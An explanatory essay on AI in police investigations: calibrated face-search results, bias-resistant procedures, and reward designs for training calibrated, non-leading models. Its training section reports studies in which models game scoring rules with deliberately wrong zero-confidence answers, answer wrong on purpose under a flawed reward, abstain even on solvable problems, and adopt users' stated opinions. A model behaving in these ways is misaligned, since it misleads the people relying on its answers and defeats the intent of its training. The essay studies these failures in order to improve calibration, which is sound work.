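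A number puzzle is much simpler than a burglary. Every test gets an immediate, truthful answer, whereas a detective may wait weeks for phone records that prove inconclusive. The hidden rules were also mostly broad, which makes disconfirming tests especially useful. When the true rule is narrower than the guess, a confirming test can expose the error. Similarly, checking whether Cole's phone was near the pharmacy is in a sense a search for evidence against him, but it can also clear him if the phone was across town, provided the detective would accept that result.

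The experiment is most relevant to assistants that choose which records to open next. An assistant that has settled on Cole could read his messages, his bank statements and every old report about him before it opens the alarm log. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models.

### What murder mysteries can test

Other researchers give models detective stories, which are closer to police work. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes two such tests. True Detective uses puzzles of around 1,200 words. WHODUNIT uses published fiction by writers such as Agatha Christie and checks whether the model names the right culprit. Some of these stories, with their solutions, may have been in the models' training data.

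A correct name also reveals little about how a model reached it. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) criticizes WHODUNIT because it doesn't ask models to pick out the sentences containing the key clues, so nobody can tell which evidence led to the answer. In an example from *AbductionBench* (2026), Gemini-3.8-Flash read a story with two suspects and correctly named the murderer, Clara, after a chaotic and contradictory chain of reasoning. A test that scored only the name would have counted this as a complete success. A detective with an unsolved case has no answer key, so they have to rely on the reasoning.

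The instructions in these tests often imply that there is an answer. The prompt in *AbductionBench* tells the model to name the murderer and describes the culprit as the suspect on whom means, motive and opportunity converge. *BALAR* (2026) gives the model a log of interrogations, then tells it that it "must now identify the real murderer" and give a one-sentence explanation. If the evidence fits five suspects equally well and the test rewards only the culprit's name, a model that picks one at random will be right 20% of the time, while a model that correctly answers "the evidence does not show who did it" will score zero.

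A murder mystery in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) has more careful instructions, which tell the model to keep an open mind and not to focus on any character too early. They also tell it to choose actions that catch the culprit as quickly as possible. Real detectives are under the same two pressures and often put speed ahead of keeping an open mind.

Unlike a detective novel, a real case file may not include the culprit, just as a gallery of faces may not. It also contains far more about some people than others, largely because police chose to investigate them. If detectives have spent three weeks on Cole, the file may have 90 documents about him and two about the deputy manager. An assistant that treats the amount of material as a sign of guilt will repeat the detectives' own suspicion to them as if it were a new finding.

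Researchers could test for this by removing the decisive clue or the culprit from a mystery and counting how often a model still names someone. They could also add harmless documents about one innocent character and see whether the model accuses that character more often.

### Finding the evidence that clears someone

The best argument for these tools is that people often don't read the whole file, and a jail call they never listen to may contain an alibi as easily as a confession. Nearly 70% of investigators in a survey by Cellebrite, a company that sells tools for extracting data from phones, said they lacked the time to review all the digital data in their cases. Case told Axios that Anchorage drops some cases because it lacks the capacity to handle them, and that a new detective can now get up to speed on an old file in hours instead of weeks.

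Even an unreliable search can be useful here. Calder and colleagues give the example of a tool that searches video for a person on a bicycle. It may miss some frames, but if officers would need weeks to watch the recordings, they might not watch them at all without the tool.

Some of the wrongful arrests described earlier might have been avoided if someone had asked an assistant what in the file did not fit the suspect. In Robert Dillon's case, an assistant could have put the manager's statement, the plate search and the distance to his home side by side in seconds, before anyone applied for a warrant.

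But an assistant can only find evidence that somebody has collected. Jalil Richardson's timesheets were with his employer, so an assistant could at most have pointed out that nobody had checked where he was that day. Calder and colleagues list a similar task, in which a model identifies what a witness statement leaves unproved. As they describe it, though, the model looks for gaps in the proof of an offense, and filling those gaps would usually help the prosecution.

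The police agencies in Axios' report credit the tools with helping to advance cases, but none gives an example of a tool helping to clear a suspect. This may have happened without becoming public, as with other leads that detectives drop early.

Defense lawyers have also begun to use AI. JusticeText, for example, helps them search police body camera footage. A lawyer who starts from the theory that the client is innocent will ask different questions from a detective and may find what the detective missed, but only if the lawyer receives the material. According to Calder and colleagues, there is no consensus in England and Wales on whether police must record and disclose the drafts and intermediate output that AI tools produce. If an AI assistant suggests another suspect and the detective does not save the answer, the defense may never find out.

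## What a calibrated, non-leading result would look like

Imagine that a man breaks into a camera shop at night and steals fourteen lenses. The shop's camera records his face, and police search a gallery of one million people. The result might look like this:

> No. 1: Neil Ward. 93% match. Prior conviction: burglary.
>
> No. 2: Ian Price. 88% match. No convictions.

Stewart and Kukucka point out that many face search systems show both a score and facts about the candidate's past. Here "No. 1" suggests that the search found the right person, readers can easily mistake "93%" for the probability that Ward is the burglar, and knowing about the conviction may make the two faces seem more alike. Nothing in the result indicates that the burglar might be someone else entirely.

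A better result for the same search would have eight parts. Researchers have tested the ideas behind some of them, mostly on witnesses and fingerprint examiners, but the format as a whole is only a proposal.

### The candidates and the numbers

The result should begin with a warning that the man in the picture may not be on the list. Without it, a reviewer may just pick the closest face. Stewart and Kukucka quote a description of candidate lists as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer", because every face belongs to a possible suspect and no choice is obviously a mistake. They propose this warning for face searches, but the evidence for it comes from eyewitness lineups. The warning would be more informative with a number, which in this case is the 29% chance, calculated in an earlier section, that the burglar is not in the gallery.

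The tool must also be able to return nobody, so that a search does not have to produce a suspect when the culprit is not in the gallery. Thresholds already make this possible, though they also remove some correct leads. An empty result should read "nobody in this gallery stands out", because the tool can miss a culprit who is in the gallery if the picture is blurry. If an officer then searches again at a lower threshold, the tool should report the first search alongside the new result. An assistant that reads case files should likewise be able to answer that the file does not show who did it.

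When there are candidates, the result should give the strength of the evidence and the assumptions behind it. Since a likelihood ratio alone is of little use to a detective at the start of a case, the tool should give the probability that each candidate is the culprit, assuming a low, a middle and a high chance that the culprit is in the gallery. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* similarly suggests a small table for DNA reports, showing how the same finding changes several different starting odds.

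The result should also state what the calculation leaves out. *Taking account of typicality in calculation of likelihood ratios* (Morrison, 2025) shows that ratios calculated from similarity scores ignore how common the features are. If Ward has a very ordinary face, his figure may be too high. A case-file assistant usually has no test data to support its suggestions, so it should not give percentages.

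The tool should rank candidates only when the difference between them is larger than the uncertainty in the test data. Otherwise it should shuffle them, because examiners' mistakes tend to involve prints near the top of a list. Stewart and Kukucka report that some fingerprint examiners already want "to remove the score and shuffle the candidate list for comparison". Ward's likelihood ratio is ten times Price's, which is probably enough to list Ward separately.

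The result should not show Ward's burglary conviction. Dror (2025) reports in *Biased and Biasing* that fingerprint experts learn a suspect's criminal history over 40% of the time, although it has no bearing on whether two prints match. The detective can look up the conviction later and weigh it separately. The tool should also crop the photos to the face, so the background does not reveal which are arrest photos. Experiments show that contextual information changes people's judgements, but not how well any particular way of hiding it works.

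### What to check and what not to do yet

To prevent tunnel vision, the result should next list the facts that could rule out each candidate, for the detective to check first. Software connected to custody records could remove anyone who was in prison at the time, and record the removal, before an examiner sees the list. For everyone else, the result should suggest quick checks, such as height, tattoos and whereabouts, and give the age of each photo. *Face Matching Lineups* (Yuen, 2024) cites research in which people matched faces much less accurately when the photos were taken several months apart. The best support for putting these checks first is O'Brien's finding that people judged a suspect more evenly after explaining how that person could be innocent. A printed list of checks may be less effective than having to give that explanation, because a detective can skip the list.

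As evidence comes in, the tool should trace each item to its origin so that nobody counts the same evidence twice. Dror compares the stages of a criminal case to slices of Swiss cheese, where an error gets through only if the holes line up. That would rarely happen if the stages were independent, but in practice each one influences the next. The tool could put everything that depends on Ward's face under one heading and everything else under another. This too is only a proposal, and *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) leaves open the statistical questions of how to combine likelihood ratios from several experts and whether to treat them as independent.

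The last part states what the result does not justify. Agencies already have such statements. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Use of Facial Recognition* forbids officers to arrest or identify anyone based solely on a possible match. SWGDE's *Position on Facial Recognition and Facial Comparison*, from a group that writes guidance on digital evidence, adds that even a trained examiner's comparison is not a positive identification. Neither rule specifies what further evidence would be enough. The draft guidance that Fitzgerald quotes is more useful, because it tells police not to rely solely on an eyewitness to corroborate the lead. General warnings did not prevent the known wrongful arrests, and nobody yet knows whether more specific ones would work better.

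### The same search, written out

Put together, the result for the camera shop would look like this:

> **The man in the picture may not be on this list.** There is about a 29% chance that he is not in the gallery, a 57% chance that he is Neil Ward, a 6% chance that he is Ian Price and a 9% chance that he is someone else in the gallery. These figures assume an even chance that the gallery of one million people includes him. If that chance were 10%, Ward's figure would fall to 17%, and if it were 90%, his figure would rise to 77%. The calculation uses only the faces and does not allow for how common each face is. A close relative could also produce a high score. The first things to check are where Ward and Price were at 2:10 a.m. on March 4 and whether their height and build fit the video. Ward's photo is from 2019 and Price's is from 2022. This result does not yet justify a lineup, a search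 of anyone's home or an arrest, even if an examiner agrees with it, because the examiner's opinion rests on the same resemblance.

(The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) The detective still gets Ward's name and can see that he is by far the most likely candidate, but now also knows that there is a 43% chance Ward is innocent, and what to do about it.

### Showing the examiner one thing at a time

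The examiner who compares the faces should not see those percentages at first. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposed Linear Sequential Unmasking, which controls the order in which forensic examiners receive information. In 2021 Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended it to every kind of forensic decision as Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded (LSU-E). An examiner starts with the evidence itself and receives other information later, and only if it is relevant. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's handwriting.

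The order in which an examiner sees information should depend on how strongly it could push them towards a conclusion, how open it is to interpretation, and how much the task requires it. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns these criteria into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst. It rates the ranks and scores from a fingerprint search 4 for biasing power and 3 for irrelevance, so examiners should see them, but late. A suspect's background gets 4 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance, which is a reason to leave it out.

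Their procedure for fingerprints, combined with Stewart and Kukucka's suggestions for faces, would work like this:

1. A second person, or the software, runs the search, hides the scores and shuffles the candidates.
2. Before seeing any candidate, the examiner describes the face in the probe image and decides whether it is clear enough to compare.
3. The examiner looks at the candidates one at a time and records a judgement on each.
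4. The software reveals the scores. The examiner may change a judgement but must explain why, and the log keeps both versions.
5. Another examiner repeats the comparison without knowing the first one's answer.

Describing the probe first makes it harder to read a candidate's features into a blurred image, as the FBI's examiners did with Mayfield's print.

The log also matters to the detective. Suppose the examiner writes "cannot tell" for Ward, then sees his high score and changes the answer to "probably the same man". The revised opinion adds almost nothing to the score. It would add more if the examiner had written it before seeing the score, although Ward is on the list only because the software found him similar.

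Some changes in the log are not due to the score. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who saw the same prints again contradicted their earlier conclusions about 10% of the time. An agency would therefore have to compare how often examiners change their minds after seeing a score with how often they do so without seeing one.

Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that revealing scores late might not prevent bias, but would make it easier to see. More and more forensic laboratories use the original method, but Quigley-McBride and colleagues found few published accounts of how they do it. Telling examiners to resist bias is probably not a substitute. Dror argues that awareness alone does not stop a bias and that trying to suppress it can make it stronger.

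Scores carry real information, which is a good argument against the most cautious version of the proposal, in which the examiner never sees them. Mueller and colleagues found that people became overconfident about difficult pairs when they saw the software's verdict without a score. With staged disclosure, the examiner still sees the scores, but later.

The result should also record who made the comparison. In the study by Heyer and colleagues, cited in Fitzgerald's slides, novices were wrong 19% of the time. Professional reviewers who did up to ten reviews a day were wrong 24% of the time, and those who did more than 50 a day were wrong 10% of the time. Better reviewers may be given more reviews, so these figures do not prove that practice helps.

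### Which lineup rules carry over

Much of this procedure resembles a well-run eyewitness lineup, but a candidate list differs from a lineup in important ways.

| Lineup rule | What it means for a candidate list |
|---|---|
| Warn that the culprit may be absent | Applies unchanged |
| The officer in charge must not know who the suspect is | The examiner should not know the scores or whom the detective suspects |
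| Record confidence immediately | Worth recording, but a poor guide to accuracy when the picture is blurry |
| Have evidence against the suspect first | Cannot apply, because the search is how police find a suspect |
| Use one suspect and several fillers | Does not apply, because everyone on the list is a possible suspect |
| Test each witness only once | Does not apply, because photos do not change as memories do and a second examiner can check them |

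Adding people known to be innocent would bring the list closer to a lineup. In a related test, Yuen asked people to compare a picture from a crime video with either one suspect or a lineup of six. The lineup made identifications of the suspect more accurate, but only on the assumption that an innocent suspect was no more likely to be picked than anyone else in it. That assumption fails for Ward. The software chose him from a million people because he resembles the burglar, so five ordinary fillers would not protect him much.

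### When the detective asks for more

If the tool has an assistant that answers questions, its replies need the same safeguards as the result itself. Without them, a detective's question can prompt a leading answer even when the original result was careful.

If the detective asks, "So it's him?", a good reply would be, "The search does not show that. He has about a 57% chance of being the man in the picture, and there is no record yet of where he was that night." If the detective insists that it must be Ward, the figures should stay the same, because the detective's confidence is not new evidence. A defense lawyer who asks, "So it isn't him?" should get the same figures.

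A few days later, the file contains more information. A taxi driver who saw the burglar leave has picked Ward from a lineup, which police held against the advice in the result. She had earlier described a tattoo on the back of the burglar's right hand. The officer who interviewed Ward wrote that he had no tattoos on his hands. Ward said he was working the night shift at a bakery, but police have not called the bakery.

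The detective now types, "Build the case against him." The assistant should respond by summarizing all the evidence about Ward. Arguing only for his guilt would produce the kind of one-sided story that leads to wrongful arrests, and if the assistant refuses to help, the detective may write the summary alone and leave out the tattoo. The search and the lineup pick point to Ward, but both depend on his face. The tattoo points away from him, and nothing connects him to the stolen lenses. The assistant should then suggest calling the bakery and checking online sales for the lenses' serial numbers, which might lead to the burglar, whoever he is.

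Finally, the detective asks for a draft warrant application. Its account of the evidence should include something like this:

> A face search of one million people returned Mr. Ward and one other candidate. The search cannot show whether the burglar is among those people. A witness later picked Mr. Ward from a lineup. He was in the lineup because his face resembled the burglar's. The witness had described a tattoo on the burglar's right hand, and Mr. Ward has none. He says he was at work. Police have not contacted his employer.

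Contrary evidence is especially important here because the judge usually hears only from the police, with no defense lawyer to argue the other side as there would be at a trial. If the detective asks for a version without the tattoo, the assistant should decline and explain that leaving it out would make the application misleading. It should also point out any local rule that the application would break, such as Detroit's rule against relying only on a face match and a lineup.

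A detective can still delete the sentence by hand. The software can save its original draft, but a supervisor or the defense could later see what was removed only if the rules require police to keep and disclose that draft.

### Whether readers would understand the numbers

A careful result is of little use if readers misunderstand it, and likelihood ratios are notoriously easy to misunderstand. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers on how people without statistical training interpret them. Many of the studies asked for people's odds before and after they heard the evidence, then divided the second figure by the first. Someone who starts at even odds, hears that the likelihood ratio is a million and moves to odds of 9 to 1 has treated the ratio as if it were 9. The median participant often treated a ratio of a million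 as if it were less than 10, and no way of presenting the ratio consistently did better.

People distinguished large ratios from small ones, but perhaps only crudely. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may have a single threshold somewhere between 100 and 450, below which all ratios seem weak and above which they all seem about equally strong.

Readers who undervalue the evidence can still accuse Ward too readily. Suppose a detective treats Ward's likelihood ratio of 2 million as if it were only 10 and starts from even odds. The detective will conclude that there is a 91% chance that Ward is the burglar, when the right figure is 57%. The mistake is starting from even odds when Ward began as one of a million people. This is the main reason to give the detective a probability that already takes the gallery into account.

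Words can be even more misleading. On a European scale that Morrison and colleagues reproduce, a ratio of at least a million counts as "extremely strong support", and one between 10,000 and a million as "very strong support". By that standard, the search provides extremely strong support for Ward being the man in the picture and very strong support for Price, even though Price has only a 6% chance of being that man. The scale describes how far the evidence should change someone's opinion, but a detective will probably think it describes how likely the candidate is to be guilty.

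Verbal scales can also fail for weak evidence. *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, published by the science writers' association NASW, describes an experiment by Kristy Martire and colleagues. Mock jurors correctly thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty when they heard that a likelihood ratio was 4.5, but less likely to be guilty than before when they heard "weak or limited" support instead. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) points out that people also interpret phrases such as "very likely" in different ways.

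A result should avoid the word "match" altogether. In Thompson's *Lay Understanding of Forensic Science*, people rated how strong different statements about a fingerprint seemed. "Match" scored 79.6, about the same as a figure of one in 10 million (77.6), while "extremely strong support" scored only 40.7.

Explaining likelihood ratios does not seem to help much. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people videos of an expert's testimony, with or without an explanation. The explanation did not reduce the prosecutor's fallacy, in which people mistake the likelihood ratio for the odds that the suspect is the source of the evidence. It may have produced slightly more correct answers, but these were rare, with 7 among the 232 people who heard the explanation and 2 among the 272 who did not. These counts leave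 out correct-looking answers from people who started from even odds, because the fallacy and correct reasoning then give the same answer.

Counts of past successes and failures are more promising. Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022), in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, gave 738 people a murder case with fingerprint evidence. Some read a likelihood ratio, and others read how many of 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs examiners had judged correctly. Those who read the counts were better at telling strong evidence from weak. In a second experiment with 499 people, those who received both tended to disregard the likelihood ratio. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, which used medical tests, 329 participants found counts easier to understand than likelihood ratios,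 and the ratios made them think the test was more accurate.

A search tool could use counts too: "In 1,000 test searches with results like this, the first candidate was the right person about 570 times. In about 290, the right person was not in the gallery." This only works if the vendor has run such tests with realistic pictures. The counts also depend on how many of the test searches used a gallery without the culprit, so using them still requires an assumption about how likely the real gallery is to include the culprit.

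The format may matter less than these studies suggest. According to *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, Bali and Martire gave people a whole expert report and found that the format of its conclusion made no significant difference. Also, most participants in this research were members of the public who judged a single suspect, so it remains uncertain how detectives would read a list of several.

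### Ignored warnings and unsolved crimes

The known wrongful arrests are good reason to doubt that detectives will read any warning. In Robert Dillon's case, the warrant application included the "93% match" but left out the caution that it was only a lead. A tool could instead put the limits in the same sentence as the name, ready for officers to copy: "A face search returned Neil Ward, with about a 57% chance of being the man in the picture; his alibi has not been checked." Officers could shorten this too, but "57%" is less likely to persuade a judge than "93% match".

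Software can also enforce some of the rules by withholding scores until the examiner has recorded a judgement, and by requiring an entry about the suspect's whereabouts before it releases a photo for a lineup. A careless officer could still record a check that never happened, but the false entry would be there for a supervisor to find.

Police can still solve crimes when results are presented this cautiously. Suppose they receive 100 results like Ward's. In about 57, the first candidate is the culprit, and in the other 43 he is not. If a check of his whereabouts clears 80% of the innocent candidates and wrongly clears 5% of the culprits, police are left with about 54 culprits and 9 innocent people. The check raises the share of culprits from 57% to 86%, but it takes 100 short inquiries and loses about three culprits. A tool that suppressed all 100 names would have lost all 57. The clearance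 rates are invented, and alibis are harder to check for people who live alone. But the example shows why a weak lead whose weakness is well described can be better than a confident lead or no lead.

A detective with little time might still drop a lead at 57% and pursue one at "93%" from a competing product. Agencies may then prefer the product that looks more certain, even if it is no more accurate.

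### Giving evidence without names

A more cautious design would give detectives evidence to check instead of suspects' names. For the camera shop, that might be the lenses' serial numbers, video from nearby streets and a list of people who knew when the shop was empty. Without a suspect, a detective cannot interpret each new fact as evidence against that suspect. This design also draws attention to records that police might otherwise neglect, such as the McDonald's order record they apparently never requested in Dillon's case.

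Sometimes, however, a clear picture of a face is the only evidence. A list of evidence can also be leading without naming a culprit. In the pharmacy case, if an assistant suggests checking Cole's phone, bank account and old key, the detective will know it has singled out Cole.

Evidence without names is the better default for assistants that read case files, because nobody can yet attach a tested probability to the suspects these assistants suggest, and a question such as "Who knew the new alarm code?" may be more useful than a name. A face search produces little except names, so a separate analyst could receive them first, check custody records and alibis, and pass on only the candidates those checks don't rule out. This would delay the names reaching the detective, perhaps by a day or two, so police would need an exception for emergencies such as a kidnapping.

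## How a model could be trained to behave this way

A vendor can use ordinary programming to make a face search tool present its results carefully, because a formula produces the probabilities and a template supplies the wording. An assistant that reads case files writes its own answers, so the vendor would have to train the model to give calibrated, non-leading ones. The vendor would first have to decide which answers to reward.

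### Why a model learns to name someone

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of language models. The model answers many questions, a program scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

Suppose a developer trains a model on burglary files and gives it a point only for naming the culprit. As in the murder mystery tests described earlier, naming someone (Cole in the pharmacy case, for example) never scores lower than abstaining, however weak the evidence. The score also doesn't depend on how confident the answer sounds, so nothing discourages the model from presenting a weak guess as a certainty.

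One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule from Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. A model then does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above *t*. If *t* is 90%, the penalty is 9, and naming Neil Ward (the man with a 57% chance in the camera shop case) would score 0.57 − 0.43 × 9, or about −3.3, on average, compared with 0 for abstaining.

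In practice, training with a penalty for wrong answers can make a model abstain too often. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports on a small model that solved about 70% of a set of grade-school math problems. With penalties of up to about 1.9, it abstained on only 1% to 3% of test problems, much as it had before training. With a penalty of about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A penalty of that size should have discouraged only answers with less than a 90% chance of being right. A police assistant trained this way might name someone in nearly every case or in almost none, depending on the penalty.

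### Rewarding an honest probability

A better reward has the model state a probability and scores it with a **proper scoring rule**, which gives the best average score when the stated probability equals the real chance. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the candidate is the culprit, 0 if not). Lower scores are better.

Suppose that in cases like Ward's the candidate is the culprit 57% of the time. A model that states 0.57 has an average loss of

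$$0.57\times(1-0.57)^2+0.43\times 0.57^2\approx 0.245,$$

and a model that states 0.9 has an average loss of

$$0.57\times(1-0.9)^2+0.43\times 0.9^2\approx 0.354.$$

The extra loss is always the square of the exaggeration, here 0.33² or about 0.109, so the model gains nothing by expressing more or less confidence than the evidence supports.

With several candidates, the rule should cover all of them plus "none of these":

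$$L=\sum_k (q_k-o_k)^2,$$

where *q*ₖ is the probability stated for possibility *k*, and *o*ₖ is 1 for the possibility that turns out to be true and 0 for the rest. In the camera shop case the possibilities are Ward, Price, someone else in the gallery and nobody in the gallery. The honest figures have an average loss of about 0.58. If the model instead divides everything between Ward and Price, 91% to 9%, the average loss rises to about 0.79. Under this rule, forgetting that the culprit may be absent is expensive.

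The rule works only if the model has to give a probability for every possibility. If it can choose whom to name and is scored only on that person, it can avoid any loss by naming someone who plainly didn't do it and stating a confidence of 0%, whereas the honest answer about Ward has a loss of 0.245. Tan and colleagues saw this happen on trivia and math questions. Models trained on the Brier score alone got almost every question wrong, and some gave answers such as "Unknown" with confidence 0.

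Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding the Brier score to the ordinary reward:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. They prove that a model maximizes this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right, along with its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p*, the average reward is *p*². Naming Ward would earn about 0.32, naming Price less than 0.01 and naming somebody obviously innocent nothing.

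If a developer counts the Brier score twice, the average reward becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct. The model then earns a higher reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose. When Tan and colleagues tried this on trivia questions with some of the source material removed, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 21% to 10%. Most people on a police candidate list have far less than a 50% chance of being the culprit, so a developer who made this mistake would lose many of the correct leads.

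Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence somewhat more than underconfidence but are still highest when the model reports its actual confidence. Models trained with these rewards tended to be less overconfident. That might suit a police tool, because exaggerating the case against an innocent person does more harm than understating a good lead.

### What this training has achieved

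Damani and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on 20,000 trivia questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering properly required two particular paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model often had to answer without the decisive evidence. This is fairly similar to working from a case file that lacks the decisive clue.

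The researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It was 0.53 before training, 0.37 after training with the ordinary reward and 0.03 after training with the new one. Accuracy was only slightly lower with the new reward, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. Instructing the model trained with the ordinary reward to reason about its uncertainty helped much less than training with the new reward, reducing its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

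The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of questions, where the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the new one. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tried to improve on this by having the model also state its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer was right, the reward penalized any gap between the two confidences. When the answer was wrong, it penalized confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer. The table shows the results for three models trained on math and tested on other kinds of questions.

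| Model | Calibration error before training | Ordinary reward | Damani and colleagues' reward | Lee and Lee's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The ordinary reward made calibration worse in every row, and both new rewards made it much better. But an error of 0.21 is still large, equal to the gap between a 57% and a 36% chance that a man is guilty. Damani and colleagues also found that when they asked the same unfamiliar question several times, the model's confidence in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%. Two detectives who asked such an assistant the same question might get different prime suspects, each with high confidence.

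In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give three answers at once, each with its own confidence, which is closer to ranking suspects. On descriptions of patients' symptoms, the confidence in the first diagnosis was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.34 for a model trained with the ordinary reward to give one answer. However, the first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained with the same kind of calibration reward to give only one. Several diagnoses could also be correct for the same patient, whereas only one suspect can be guilty when one person committed the crime.

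On hard trivia questions with missing paragraphs, the model's three answers included the right one in fewer than 30% of cases, but its confidences in them still tended to add up to 100%. The rules allowed a lower total, but the model rarely tried one during training, so it never learned that this would bring a higher reward. A police assistant with this habit would divide 100% of the probability of guilt among the three people it named. Adding "none of these" as a fourth answer with its own probability might prevent this, though Puri and colleagues did not test that.

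### Why closed police cases are poor labels

All of these rewards need a known right answer. Police have thousands of closed cases, so it seems natural to train a model on the case files and use the convictions as the answers.

A convicted person may be innocent. While Uriah Courtney and Kees B. were in prison, a collection of closed cases would have listed both as culprits. A model trained on their files would have been rewarded for discounting the tachograph data that showed Kees B. could not have arrived in time. Tan and colleagues warn that errors in judging which answers are correct may carry over into a model's confidence. Wrongful convictions are worse than random errors because many share a cause, such as a witness who picked a lookalike, so the model would learn to give too much weight to the kinds of evidence that misled the police.

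People whom police never investigated have no label, and neither do unsolved crimes. Suppose a tool puts forward 100 first candidates like Ward, of whom 57 are guilty. Police convict 50 of the guilty men and 5 of the innocent ones, and the other 45 cases stay open. These figures are invented, but the result does not depend much on them. The records would name the first candidate as the culprit in all 55 closed cases. A model trained on those cases would learn to give such candidates a 100% probability of guilt, although the true figure is 57%. Cases in which the culprit was not in the file are especially likely to stay unsolved, so the training data would include few of them.

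The tool can also influence its own future training data. If it names a man, and police then investigate him and he pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence, his case becomes another training example of the tool being right.

Better records would help. If departments kept every lead that an alibi ruled out, the data would at least include some wrong first candidates. Cases in which DNA or another independent finding later settled who did it would be useful for testing, but they are few and unusual. (Face search has less of a problem here. Its developers can use pairs of photos of people whose identity they know from other records, with no need to know who committed any crime.)

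### Case files with a known culprit

The alternative is to invent cases. None of the experiments above used criminal cases, so what follows is a proposal assembled from methods that researchers have tried on other subjects. For a burglary, it might work like this:

1. A program decides what happened, including who did it, who had a key and where everyone was that night.
2. The program decides what evidence the police have, using fixed frequencies. For example, one innocent person in twenty owns a red coat, and a witness picks a close lookalike a fifth of the time.
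3. A language model writes the statements, logs and reports from those facts. It does not receive the culprit's name, so it can't drop hints.
4. The program removes the culprit from a set share of the files, along with every document that mentions them, and removes the decisive clue from some of the others.
5. The model in training reads the file and gives a probability for each person and for "none of these", and the program applies the scoring rule.

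Because the program knows the frequencies, it can often calculate the correct probability with Bayes' rule and compare the model's answer with both that probability and the name of the culprit. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that a developer who knows the right label, as with synthetic data, can train directly on the scoring rule without reinforcement learning and reach the same result with less noise. This is simplest for a model that only outputs probabilities. An assistant that reasons in writing first would probably still need reinforcement learning.

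The share of training files without the culprit matters because the model will learn it as a prior. By the earlier calculation, if the culprit is present in 90% of the training files but only 10% of real ones, the model would give Ward a 77% probability of being the culprit when the right figure is 17%. A developer could vary the share, state it in each prompt and teach the model to adjust its estimates to match.

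Models may not learn such adjustments easily. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) gave a model a required confidence level with each trivia question and made the penalty for a mistake depend on that level. This produced no consistent improvement, although they had only about 500 training questions.

Training also needs to include questions that can't be answered from the files. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward for recognizing such questions and stating what information is missing, which made a small model better at both. "Nobody has checked where Cole was" is more useful to a detective than a bare refusal.

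Training data should include examples of each kind of unanswerable question. In *TIAR* (2026), models trained to abstain did so on 96% to 100% of questions whose answers are unknown, but on only about 46% of questions that rested on a false assumption. "How did Cole get the new alarm code?" is of the second kind, since nothing in the pharmacy file shows that he had it.

### Pairs that should get the same answer

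A scoring rule alone might not stop a leading question from changing the answer. The developer can make two versions of a file that differ only in something that should not matter, and add a penalty when the probabilities differ:

$$\text{penalty}=\lambda\sum_k (q_k-q'_k)^2,$$

where *q* and *q*′ are the answers to the two versions and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. One version might ask "Who could have done this?" and the other "Cole's alibi looks weak to me. Who could have done this?" Other pairs would put the documents in a different order, or add extra copies of a report that is already in the file. If Cole's probability rose from 30% to 45%, his part of the sum would be 0.15², or 0.0225.

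Researchers have tried a closely related method, called consistency training, on general knowledge questions. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then trained it to give the same answer when the user began by stating a preference for a wrong one. A second method trained the model to have similar internal activations for both versions of the question. Both methods made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models less likely to adopt the user's opinion, and the first did so without reducing the models' accuracy on ordinary questions.

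In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four versions of consistency training, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but correct hints lost about as much influence. In training, the hint always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the versions removed less than a tenth of its influence.

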